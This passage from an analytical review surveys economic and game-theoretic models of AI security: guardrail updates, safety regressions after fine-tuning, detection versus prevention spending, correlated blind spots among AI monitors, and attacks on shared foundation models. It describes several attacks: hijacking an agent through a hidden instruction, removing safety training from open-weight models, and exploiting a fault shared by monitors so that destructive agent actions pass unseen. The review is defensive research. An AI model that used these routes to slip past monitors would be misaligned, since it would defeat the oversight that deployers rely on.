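Repairs can generalise beyond the attack that prompted them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a guardrail, a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of a larger one. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, the system uses them to generate about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, and retrains the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further help. A threat counted as closed when the guardrail reached a target score on it, so some attacks of that kind could still get through.

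Majumdar and Chavan's bound still applies when some repairs fail, as long as the failed repairs do no damage. If only half of repairs work, a 1% chance of discovery is effectively 0.5%, and the defender needs about twice as many rounds.

Their assumption that updates never undo a repair is much harder to justify. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open language models on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Safety got worse in all six possible task orders. On average, the share of 240 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B complied with rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and for Mistral-7B it rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

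They prevented this by mixing 500 old safety examples into the 5,000 for each new task. With their combined method, compliance fell to 1.1% for Llama and 7.4% for Mistral, but Mistral then refused 61.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0%. A gentler method trained the models only to reproduce their original outputs on the old examples. It kept Mistral close to its starting point on both measures, so most of the original faults remained.

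A repaired model can relapse for reasons other than losing the repair. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers trained models to stop following cues in a prompt, then gave them some harmless further training. The models started following cues again, but cue following also increased in models that had never been repaired. For one of the two model families, the difference between the repaired and unrepaired models was within the noise.

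Updating a malware detector can also undo earlier repairs. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues updated detectors with three months of new apps at a time. Up to 3–6% of the malicious apps that a detector had caught before an update got past it afterwards, even when its average performance improved. With one standard method the rate was 3.4%, and a training penalty for changing correct answers cut it to 1.2%. Retraining on all the old data as well as the new still left about 1.2%. These lapses matter because old malware families reappear (*SEED*, 2026). Even an update meant to make a model harder to fool can let through attacks that used to fail, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found in image recognition.

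If each closed weakness in the coverage model reopens with probability f per round, the share of weaknesses that are open settles at f/(e + f) instead of zero. With e at 1% and 1,000 possible attacks, f has to be below about 1 in 100,000 to keep the average number of open weaknesses under one. Suppose a defender tests every day, updates its detector every 90 days and loses repairs at the rates Ghiani and colleagues measured. On average, about 37 of the 1,000 weaknesses would be open at the 3.4% rate, and 13 with the penalty. The defender would still be far better off than without testing, but it would never reach complete coverage, even if no new attacks appeared.

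Replacing the whole model is riskier still. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with automated attacks. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4, but the study had too few runs to show that these differences were statistically significant. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, so a list of old attacks is a poor guide to a new model's weaknesses. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four.

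Majumdar and Chavan recognise that a defender has to check that its repairs last, and they propose doing this with a growing list of known attacks and harmless requests. Before releasing an update, the defender confirms that its filter blocks every attack on the list and lets every harmless request through, so a filter that refuses everything would fail. They built a prototype with Lean, a proof checker, and garak, which scans language models for weaknesses.

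Because a language model's answers vary, seeing an attack fail once after a repair proves little. A defender who wants 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time has to see it fail 299 times in a row. Retesting also covers only the exact cases on the list. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a patch can hide a behaviour that a paraphrase of the original request still triggers.

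## Should defensive AI go into detection or prevention as both sides improve?

Majumdar and Chavan's defender divided its money between closing weaknesses early and recovering quickly from break-ins. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study the broader choice between detection and prevention for banks whose AI agents can move money and change records, and whose attackers also use AI. One example of prevention is giving an agent read-only access to a database, so that someone who hijacks the agent cannot delete the records. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names.

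One game model separates reversible harm, such as an outage that a backup can fix, from irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer data or a fraudulent payment that has already settled. In that model, once attackers are capable enough, a defender on a fixed budget should put all of it into prevention.

### How detection redirects attacks

Suppose an attacker has one unit of effort to divide between two routes. Detectors watch one route and can't see the other, which leads to irreversible harm. If the defender spends D on detection and the attacker puts a share x of its effort into the watched route, the harm in Nagaraj and Lee's example is

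watched route: e^(−D) × √x

hidden route: 0.4 × √(1 − x)

The square roots mean that each further bit of effort on a route does less damage. The attacker does best when the last bit of effort does the same damage on both routes, which puts a share 0.16/(0.16 + e^(−2D)) of its effort on the hidden one:

| Detection spending | Effort on hidden route | Harm by hidden route | Harm by watched route | Total harm |
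|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Nagaraj and Lee call this *deflection*. Detection makes the irreversible harm 2.7 times as large. Total harm falls by 63%, and it cannot rise in this model because detection makes some of the attacker's options worse and none better. Spending 4 on detection leaves the defender worse off only if the defender considers a unit of irreversible harm more than 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible harm. That seems plausible for a bank that a corrupted ledger could ruin, but less so for many other firms.

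The result also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort. If it can instead buy as much effort as it likes at a constant price, perhaps by renting more AI agents, it chooses its effort on each route separately, so watching one route doesn't shift effort to the other. Suppose the price is such that the attacker would buy one unit of effort when there is no detection. As the defender spends more on detection, irreversible harm then stays at 0.15 and total harm falls from 1.08 to about 0.15. Deflection is a problem when the attacker's effort is scarce, which is a reasonable description of a small team of human hackers, but AI agents may be making it less accurate.

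### Splitting a fixed budget

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if prevention removes half of the opportunities for irreversible harm, the same amount of attacking succeeds half as often. The attacker also halves its effort because it has less to gain, so the rate of catastrophes falls to a quarter of what it was. With their numbers, the chance of a catastrophe over the period drops from 15% to 4%.

They put these effects together for a defender who has a budget B, spends D on detection and spends the rest on prevention:

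total risk = b e^(−D) + λ(1 + kD) e^(−2(B − D))

Here b e^(−D) is the reversible harm and the rest is the irreversible harm. The attacker's capability, λ, is the irreversible harm the attacker would do if the defender spent nothing. The 1 + kD term accounts for deflection, and the 2 in the exponent accounts for the two effects of prevention.

Start with the whole budget in prevention and move a little of it to detection. Reversible harm falls at rate b. Irreversible harm rises at rate λ(2 + k)e^(−2B), because prevention has lost money and detection has deflected some attacks. Detection is therefore not worth starting when

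λ ≥ b e^(2B) / (2 + k)

Each further transfer saves less and costs more, so if the first one doesn't pay, none will. When b, B and k are all 1, the threshold is e²/3, or about 2.46:

| Attacker's capability λ | Share of budget for detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 2.46 or more | 0% |

This result depends much more on the size of the budget than on deflection. Without deflection (k = 0), the threshold rises only to 3.7, whereas doubling the budget raises it to 18. The advice to spend nothing on detection therefore applies to a defender whose budget is small relative to the threat.

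The formula also assumes that prevention deters attackers but detection doesn't, although a good detector's value in the alarm game came mainly from deterrence. If detection also had a double effect on reversible harm, the threshold would double to 4.9. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative, so 2.46 is not an estimate of when a real company should stop monitoring.

### Can detection stop irreversible harm?

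In the formula, detection does not reduce irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee justify this by assuming that the harmful act takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the attacker. If the rate is 5% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, however many monitors the defender runs. Their example is a trading firm, which can't undo an oversized trade once it has gone through. Such firms set a hard limit on order size at the point where orders leave the firm, so an AI agent can't send an order above it.

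The final act of an attack may be instantaneous, but the attacker usually has to get through several steps first, as in Garg and Dev's zero-trust example. A 30% chance of catching an intruder at each of five steps would let only 17% through. The assumption fits best when the attacker can hijack an agent that already holds the dangerous permission, since a single hidden instruction may then be enough.

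Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitors can help if there is a delay between when an action starts and when it becomes final. They classify the delay, such as a waiting period before large payments settle, as prevention. But the delay is useful only if a person or system checks the payments during it. A bank that followed the all-prevention rule literally would have the waiting period but nothing checking the payments, so spending on prevention and spending on detection are partly complements.

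### When the attacker keeps improving

Nagaraj and Lee next let the attacker's capability grow. Suppose it starts at 1 and grows at rate g, so that it reaches e^(gt) after t years, and that detection must grow with it to keep reversible harm in check. In their example, detection costs 0.5 a year for each unit of the attacker's capability. The defender discounts future costs at rate r, so the cost in year t counts as 0.5e^(gt) × e^(−rt) = 0.5e^(−(r − g)t) today. Adding this up over all future years gives

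cost of keeping detection level = 0.5 / (r − g)

Deleting the dangerous capability from the defender's own systems instead costs a single payment of 2, and it works against attackers of any strength.

The defender may be unable to remove a capability completely and may have to harden it step by step. Irreversible harm is then proportional to the attacker's capability times e^(−P), where P is the amount of hardening. Each unit of P cuts the harm by the same percentage, so if the attacker's capability grows exponentially at rate g, P only has to rise by g per unit of time to hold the harm constant. At 0.5 per unit of hardening, this costs 0.5g/r.

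That is cheap as long as a stronger attacker doesn't find new ways in. If each unit of its capability opens new weaknesses that undo 0.5 units of hardening a year, the defender has to replace them too, at an extra cost of 0.25/(r − g). With r at 10% a year, the total discounted costs are:

| Attacker's growth per year | Detection | Deletion | Hardening, no new openings | Hardening, new openings |
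|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3.75% | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 9% | 50 | 2 | 0.45 | 25 |

If new weaknesses keep appearing, hardening costs about half as much as detection at any growth rate g, and both costs grow without limit as g approaches r. Hardening's advantage grows without limit only if greater capability exposes no new weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan reached a related result for a growing attack surface, where the defender eventually closes each weakness but always has others open.

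A defender with a budget of 8 can hold detection steady only if the attacker grows by 3.75% a year or less. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a budget of 10 would be enough at 5%. Finite budgets stop being enough only once the growth rate g reaches r, though they write that this happens above 3.75%. They also warn against reading the table as a price comparison, because detection limits reversible harm while deletion removes irreversible harm. They advise a defender who can't afford both to secure itself against irreversible harm and accept that it won't control the rest.

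### If attackers grow faster than the discount rate

All these sums assume that r is greater than g. If attackers' capability doubles every two years, g is about 35% a year, far above the 10% discount rate in the example, and the cost of matching it for ever is infinite. The cost over a limited period is finite, and a budget of 8 would keep detection steady for a little over six years. An organisation that replaces its whole security system every five years could reasonably plan over that kind of period, and the infinite total would be of little use to it.

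The calculations also hold the price of detection fixed while the attacker improves, but a defender can use better AI too. If the price of a unit of detection falls at rate h, the cost becomes 0.5/(r + h − g). When h equals g, the cost stays at 5 however fast both sides improve, which is close to what happened in Bono's contest when AI became cheaper for everyone. Nagaraj and Lee say they do not model growth in the defender's own capability. The result that detection becomes unaffordable therefore applies when attackers' AI improves faster than the defender's, and they do not estimate either rate.

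Deleting a useful capability also costs more than the table shows. Suppose an AI agent's authority to make payments is worth 0.5 a year to the company. Removing it costs another 5 in lost use, so deletion costs 7 in total, and more if agents become more useful over time. Deletion makes the most sense for permissions that agents hold but rarely need, and a company can look for those before it decides how much monitoring to give up.

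### Containment or runaway

The table takes the attacker's growth as given. In another version, Nagaraj and Lee let it depend on how much there is to exploit. With their numbers, the attacker's capability a and the defender's hardening P change as follows:

growth rate of a = 0.5e^(−P) − 0.1

change in P = 0.3 − 0.5a

The attacker's capability grows more slowly as the defender hardens its systems, and declines without maintenance. The defender adds 0.3 units of hardening per unit of time, while the attacker undoes 0.5 units for each unit of its capability.

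Capability a and hardening P stay constant when a is 0.6 and P is about 1.61. This balance is an unstable *saddle point*, so a small change can move the system in favour of the attacker or the defender. Suppose both start below these values. If hardening reaches 1.61 before capability reaches 0.6, capability starts to fall and hardening keeps rising. If capability reaches 0.6 first, hardening starts to erode, which makes capability grow faster, until no hardening is left.

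The starting position therefore determines the outcome. The defender contains the attacker if a starts below about 0.39 when P starts at 1, 0.74 when P starts at 2, and 1.08 when P starts at 3. A defender who begins late may have to do far more than one who begins early, because adding 0.3 a year is enough only if a starts below the limit.

Containment is possible only because hardening slows the attacker's growth. Nagaraj and Lee support this with a separate calculation in which the attacker chooses its capability once, for profit. As hardening rises from 0 to 4, the attacker's best investment falls from 4.0 to 0.07. An attacker who builds tools for one kind of target might behave like this, but one who rents a general AI model won't, because the model's developer improves it for other customers regardless of how secure a bank is. If the attacker's capability starts at 0.1 and grows by 35%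 a year whatever the defender does, it passes 0.6 after about five years, and a defender whose effort stays constant then starts to fall behind. To stay ahead, the defender has to harden its systems at an increasing rate, and its own AI would have to help with that.

Nagaraj and Lee say their model is not a full differential game, in which both sides would choose their actions continuously and each choice would be a best response to the other's. Their defender adds hardening at a constant rate even as it loses, whereas a real defender might notice and spend more, and a real attacker might respond to that.

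### An attacker who learns from every victim

Li and Liao simulate a race in which both sides do improve. One ransomware attacker faces nine targets over 100 rounds, and all of them start with the same AI level. The chance that an attack succeeds is

1 − e^(−A/T)

where A is the attacker's AI level and T is the target's. An attack costs 20% of the value of the target's data. The attacker picks the targets that have been most profitable so far, as far as its budget allows, and raises its ransom demand by 10% after a payment or lowers it by 10% after a refusal. A target pays if the demand is no more than its data are worth. After each round, every player's AI improves by an amount that depends on its past success, on luck and on its opponent's strength, since a stronger opponent teaches more. These gains shrink over time.

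The attacker's wealth grew despite setbacks. In the run that Li and Liao describe in detail, the attacker ended with better AI than six of the nine targets, including four that had been ahead of it earlier. They think this is probably because the attacker learns from all its targets, while each target learns only from the attacks it suffers. The explanation is plausible, since ransomware groups share tools and companies often keep quiet about breaches. Li and Liao could have tested it by using fewer targets, but they report no such runs.

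The starting assumptions also favour the attacker. When AI levels are equal, 63% of attacks succeed. If victims pay nearly the full value of their data, the attacker profits unless the target's AI is about 4.5 times as strong as the attacker's. So it is not surprising that the attacker's wealth grows whichever side learns faster.

In the model, targets can defend themselves only with better AI. Suppose a company also keeps good backups, so recovering its data is worth only 30% of the data's full value to the company. At equal AI levels, the attacker then expects to collect at most 19% of the full value from an attack that costs 20% of it, so it does better to leave the company alone. (This ignores threats to publish stolen data, which backups don't prevent.) Backups remove the prize, as Nagaraj and Lee expect prevention to do, and their value doesn't depend on how capable the attacker has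 become.

### Attacking your own systems first

A defender who waits for real attacks will learn more slowly than an attacker with thousands of victims. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should build AI agents that can attack and use them against their own systems before attackers strike. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, this is detection if the defender uses the results to write better alarms, and prevention if the defender removes the weaknesses the agents find. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using defensive AI for this kind of prevention, to find and remove dangerous permissions.

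The case is that attackers can profit at a lower success rate when each attempt costs less, as in Ebel and Mitra's model. Unreliable agents are then good enough, and small or unusual systems that used to be too much trouble become worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that AI developers can prevent this by training models to refuse, because attackers can run models with publicly available weights on their own machines, where they can cheaply remove the safety training and nobody monitors what they do.

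Zhuo and colleagues propose that researchers build tests covering every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests omit, such as combining several weaknesses into one break-in. They also propose that developers train attacking agents by trial and error in *cyber ranges*, which are isolated copies of real systems. Success is easy to check there, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Organisations would then keep the strongest agents inside audited ranges and turn what they find into patches, tests and separate agents that can only defend.

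This is an argument, not an experiment, and Zhuo and colleagues discuss several objections. Two are that realistic records of attacks are scarce and that an agent that can break into systems is dangerous if it reaches the wrong people. They admit that safety training may not prevent such misuse and suggest strict controls on access. To the objection that attackers may be slow to adopt AI, they reply that cheap automation has usually spread even when it was unreliable. They also consider the objection that AI progress may stall, which looks weaker now than in February 2026. *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July, notes that the British government's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used the same model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's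 public release.

The timing of Mozilla's work matters because faster AI for both sides may not help the defender much. *The Oracle's Gambit* models the race to patch or exploit each flaw as a Markov game. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it is released, and write an exploit.

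Suppose each step of finding, writing or testing has a 25% chance of success per round, shipping takes one round, and a tenth of users install the patch in each round after that. The defender needs 23 rounds on average to protect everyone. The attacker needs 8 to have an exploit ready, so some users are exposed for about 15 rounds. If better AI raises the chance to 50% for both sides, the defender needs 17 rounds and the attacker 4, which still leaves 13 rounds of exposure. If only the defender has the better AI, the exposure falls to 9 rounds.

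The game in the paper is more detailed and uses capability estimates from a panel of language models. Giving the defender early access to a new model was the best policy for both the defender and the AI company across the range of estimates tried. The benefit of early access is limited because, in the example, the defender spends 10 of its 17 rounds waiting for users to install the patch, and better AI for finding flaws doesn't shorten that wait.

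## What happens when many defenders depend on one model and on each other?

Most of the games so far have a single defender. In practice, defenders buy AI from the same few developers and connect their systems to those of suppliers and customers, and a defender that improves its own protection can push attackers towards other defenders.

### Ten monitors with one blind spot

Monitors that run on the same underlying model share its faults, a situation that researchers call a *monoculture*. Suppose a bank has N AI monitors watching an agent that makes payments. Each monitor scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour looks, and the bank averages the scores. Each score contains an error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. To get the variance of the average, add up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each, then divide by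 N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²) / N² = σ²[(1 − r)/N + r]

Adding monitors shrinks the first term in the brackets and leaves the second alone. The table gives the share of a single monitor's error variance that remains:

| Monitors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 73% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 70.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 70% |

Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to monitors that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. They advise defenders to vary what the monitors observe. A fifth monitor that reads the same activity log as the other four adds almost nothing, and an attacker who forges the log misleads all five. Running the monitors at different times shortens the gaps when none is running, but it doesn't remove an error present at every check.

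Such errors slow detection. Monitors can also miss some attacks entirely. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, but none checks what those operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the main code at the same rate, the counts don't change, however many monitors there are.

Sharing a model matters even more when the bank needs only one monitor to raise an alarm. Suppose each of ten monitors misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in ten billion gets past all ten. If half of each monitor's misses come from a fault in the shared model, at least 5% of attacks get past all ten. An attacker who discovers the fault can use it in every attack.

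Tests on other tasks suggest that r is high. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a language model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they were no more accurate than one copy alone. Using models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation comes from events nobody could have foreseen, which make every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

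The legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) have fixed answers, so surprises can't explain the models' shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. None of these tests involved intrusions, so they don't give a value of r for security monitors.

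### When the shared model becomes the best target

A shared model also gives an attacker one place to strike many firms. Nagaraj and Lee compare two attacks. An attack on the shared model does harm M to each of its K users, costs the attacker C and carries an expected penalty P, because the authorities will try hard to find whoever did it. An attack on a single firm does harm v and costs c. If a unit of harm is worth λ to the attacker, the shared model is the better target when λMK − C − P is greater than λv − c, or

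K > (C + P − c + λv) / (λM)

Suppose M = 1, v = 3, C = 10 and c = 1. A criminal who wants money, with λ = 1 and an expected penalty of 20, prefers to attack the shared model once it has more than 32 users. A hostile state that wants disruption and expects no penalty, with λ = 5, prefers to attack it once it has at least 5 users. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the thresholds are about 36 users for a profit-seeking attacker and 5 for a disruptive one.

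Each firm that adopts the model makes it a more attractive target, which raises the risk for the other users. Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose how hard to try. They measure the average harm per firm in the worst 5% of outcomes, which in their example is 0.16 with one user, 0.75 with 60 users and 1.15 with 100 or more. If the chance of an attack were fixed at 3%, the figure would be 0.75 for any number of users.

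These results assume that the cost of attacking the shared model doesn't grow with its number of users. But a provider with more customers can afford better security, and if each new customer adds more to the attacker's cost than to its gain, the shared model never becomes the best target. Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to help bring this about by supervising foundation-model providers as critical suppliers to the financial system, and by charging firms more as their dependence on one provider grows.

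They also warn against judging the danger from past incidents. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a disruptive attacker hits the shared model and does 10 units of harm, while ordinary criminals do much less. The average harm in the worst 4% of outcomes is then 10, whatever the criminals do, but they will cause most of the recorded incidents. A record without disruptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the 4% is an assumption.

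### Why firms under-protect when a breach can spread

Firms that don't share an AI model can still infect each other. Nagaraj and Lee cite NotPetya, whose damage spread from firm to firm along supply chains. In their model, each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, at a cost that rises with its square. Prevention reduces a firm's breaches from direct attacks, but the firm also catches a fraction t of the breaches at every firm linked to it. Those firms catch breaches from their own neighbours, so breaches can spread along chains of any length.

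Suppose six firms are all linked to one another and t is 0.1. Preventing one direct breach at a firm saves that firm 1.09 breaches on average, because 0.09 would have come back to it through the others. It saves 2 breaches across all six firms. Each firm weighs the cost of prevention against its own 1.09 and ignores the 0.91 saved at the other firms. If an isolated firm facing the same costs would choose a prevention level of 30%, each of the six chooses 33%, while the level that minimises their combined costs is 60%. Moving to 60% would cut breaches by about 40%, but the firms' total costs, including the extra prevention, would fall by only 8%.

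Nagaraj and Lee simulated 200 firms with an average of six links each. Requiring every firm to meet at least its socially best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%. With their parameters, the saving is roughly 14% after subtracting the cost of the extra prevention. The required minimum is highest for firms whose breaches reach the most others, so a regulator would need a fairly good map of the links.

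In this model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so an agreement among all the firms to act together won't work unless somebody enforces it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only a required minimum or cutting the links closes the gap. Making firms pay for the breaches they pass on should also work, since they would then count the harm to others as their own.

Cutting links can limit an outbreak too. Suppose each breached firm infects two others on average, and let S be the share of firms that a large outbreak reaches. A firm escapes with probability e^(−2S), so S = 1 − e^(−2S), and S is about 80%. Dividing the firms into 16 equal groups with no links between them limits an outbreak from one break-in to about 5% of all firms. But an attacker who gets into all 16 groups reaches 80% again, so Nagaraj and Lee advise giving the groups separate passwords and suppliers as well.

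### Shared signals and the number of attack surfaces

Information can travel along the same links. Bono extends his spending contest to a company with N attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. In his main case, the company has a fixed capacity s for processing signals, so each surface gets s/N. Clues found on one surface may also help to detect attacks on another. If γ is the share of their value that carries over, the useful signal on each surface is

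(s/N)[1 + γ(N − 1)]

This replaces s in the arms race ratio from the one-surface model. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a company with one surface before either side has AI, so that a first unit of AI does more for the defender than for the attacker:

| Attack surfaces | No sharing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
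| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Bono proves the results in the two outer columns. Without sharing, each new surface dilutes the defence, and with full sharing the number of surfaces does not affect the ratio. Even a little sharing limits the ratio, which cannot exceed 5 when γ is 0.1, however many surfaces there are.

The risk can change even when the ratio is constant, because the attacker needs to get through only one surface. In the earlier one-surface example, 3.75 units of defender AI kept the breach probability at 5% against an attacker without AI. With ten surfaces and the same 3.75 units, the chance that at least one fails is 40% with full sharing and 81% with no sharing.

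Full sharing is also an extreme case, in which a clue is worth as much on every other surface as on the one where it appeared. The dilution comes from assuming a fixed processing capacity, which fits a team of analysts better than software. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, the ratio no longer depends on that number, even without sharing. Bono takes γ as given and doesn't model the cost of raising it.

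Sharing may discourage elaborate attacks, since an attack that crosses several surfaces leaves clues on each. Bono shows that above some level of γ the attacker prefers a simpler attack on one surface. But he comes close to assuming this threshold, because his conditions require the elaborate attack's advantage to fall steadily as γ rises and eventually turn negative. He expects an attacker with a lot to gain, such as a state, to switch to simpler methods rather than give up.

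### Too much private defence, too little sharing

Bono argues that, in a population of companies, each spends too much on its own defence and contributes too little to shared detection. He says he has not derived either claim from a game with many defenders, but small examples show the reasoning.

Suppose an attacker will hit the less protected of two identical firms and do 10 units of damage. Extra protection costs 2 and does nothing except make the other firm the easier target. With no extra protection, each firm expects to lose 5. A firm that buys it alone loses only 2, while the other loses 10. Both firms therefore buy it, and each expects to lose 7 without being any safer.

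Sharing threat signals has the opposite problem. Suppose ten firms can each pay 2 to share their signals, and each contribution saves every firm 0.5. A contribution is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the firm that pays 2 for it, so no firm shares. Bono notes that no single company can replace this kind of information, because some attack campaigns are visible only across many organisations.

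Bono and Nagaraj and Lee seem to disagree about whether firms protect themselves too much or too little, but the answer depends on how one firm's protection affects the others. Firms buy too much protection if it only diverts the attacker to another firm, and too little if it stops a breach from spreading. Most real protection probably does some of both, and neither model measures which effect is larger.

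### Defenders who copy each other

Companies may copy others that seem to be doing well instead of working out their own best strategy. An *evolutionary game* models this as a population in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread and those with below-average payoffs become less common. In the standard version, the share x of players using a strategy changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff.

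Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, study a population of attackers and a population of defenders in which every defender has the same tools. Let v be the chance that a defence stops an attack, c_a the cost of an attack and b_a the attacker's gain from success. Attacking defended targets pays as long as b_a(1 − v) exceeds c_a. If an attack costs 0.4 and is worth 0.7, it stops paying once the defence works more than 43% of the time. (The paper misprints the sign in one version of this condition, but its stability table agrees with the version here.)

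In 100,000 games with random payoffs, the most common stable outcome was that everyone defends and everyone attacks, which occurred in 39.8% of games. When attackers faced a modest expected fine, the most common outcome became defence without attacks. Because the payoffs were random, these results show how the model tends to behave, not how often real networks end up in each state.

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, give 100 defenders a choice between strong AI-based protection and a basic kind. Strong protection stops 82% of attacks and costs 0.41, while basic protection stops 75% and costs 0.20. With their baseline numbers, a defender's payoffs are:

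| | Everyone attacks | Nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 0.165 | 0.34 |
| Basic protection | 0.188 | 0.35 |

Basic protection gives defenders a slightly higher payoff than strong protection in both columns, so more of them adopt it. But attackers gain 0.30 from each attack on a defender with basic protection and lose 0.51 from each attack on one with strong protection. If all defenders chose strong protection, attacks would stop and each defender would get 0.34. Instead, they choose basic protection and each get 0.188. The paper describes this as unequal access to AI, although the ordinary defenders in its model all face the same prices.

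### What commitment and subsidies add

Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always use strong protection and whom others can copy. They could be government agencies or regulated companies. A defender with basic protection who compares itself with one using strong protection switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the payoff advantage of strong protection and β is how closely copying follows payoffs. Under attack, Δ is −0.022. If β is 0.1, the chance of switching is almost exactly one half, so copying is close to random. The committed defenders never switch back, and the population drifts towards strong protection. If β is 100, the chance is only 10%, and basic protection wins. Commitment alone makes the secure outcome reliable only when almost all the defenders are committed.

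A subsidy that pays the committed defenders' full costs changes this. In the model, z subsidised defenders raise the payoff that others associate with strong protection by 0.41 × z/100. Five add 0.0205, just short of the 0.022 gap, and six add 0.0246, just enough to close it. This is why Bashir and colleagues find that about six subsidised defenders in 100 make the secure outcome stable.

They repeated the comparison in 10,000 random games:

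| Committed defenders | Use of strong protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 81% | 10.8% |
| 6, with subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| All 100 | 100% | 9.1% |

The subsidy's success depends on the questionable assumption that ordinary defenders will copy subsidised ones without accounting for the subsidy. An ordinary defender who switches to strong protection still pays the full price and does slightly worse than with basic protection, so a company that checked its own accounts would switch back. In the same model, paying every defender 0.023 to use strong protection would make it the better choice for everyone. This would cost 2.3 in total, slightly less than the 2.46 needed for six full subsidies.

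Bashir and colleagues also report that the subsidy raises defenders' average payoff from 0.274 to 0.315 when ten are committed. The increase of 0.041 equals the subsidy, ten payments of 0.41 spread over 100 defenders, so once the government's spending is counted, the defenders and the government together are no better off than with commitment alone. The subsidy does make the secure outcome more stable, which matters if defenders follow payoffs closely.

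### Defenders on a grid

In those two models, anyone can meet and copy anyone else. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, July 2026) places 10,000 agents on a square grid where each deals only with its four neighbours. Every agent decides whether to attack its neighbours and whether to defend itself, then copies a neighbour with a probability that depends on how much better that neighbour is doing.

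In a population where everyone meets everyone, attackers and peaceful defenders both remained common over a wide range of attack costs and defence strengths. On the grid, the boundary between the two was sharp, and peaceful defenders dominated over a much larger range. Snapshots show peaceful defenders forming clusters. Those inside a cluster face no attacks, so they do well, and agents at the edge copy them. When an attack cost 0.7 and was worth 0.7, peaceful defenders took over almost the whole grid.

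Part of the difference may arise because the mixed population had only 100 agents, and chance has more influence in a small group. The clusters also depend on attackers being neighbours who can change sides. This assumption could fit states that both spy on and protect themselves from each other, but it doesn't fit ransomware gangs, which don't stop attacking because their victims are doing well. Bashir and colleagues leave other kinds of network, including those with a few highly connected members, to future work.

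They suggest that organising AI defenders into local networks could make systems more resilient without further incentives. On their grid, agents imitate the neighbours they are linked to, but a breach at one agent never spreads to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, breaches do spread along links, and adding more links makes every firm less safe.

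## Do the models' assumptions and predictions hold up?

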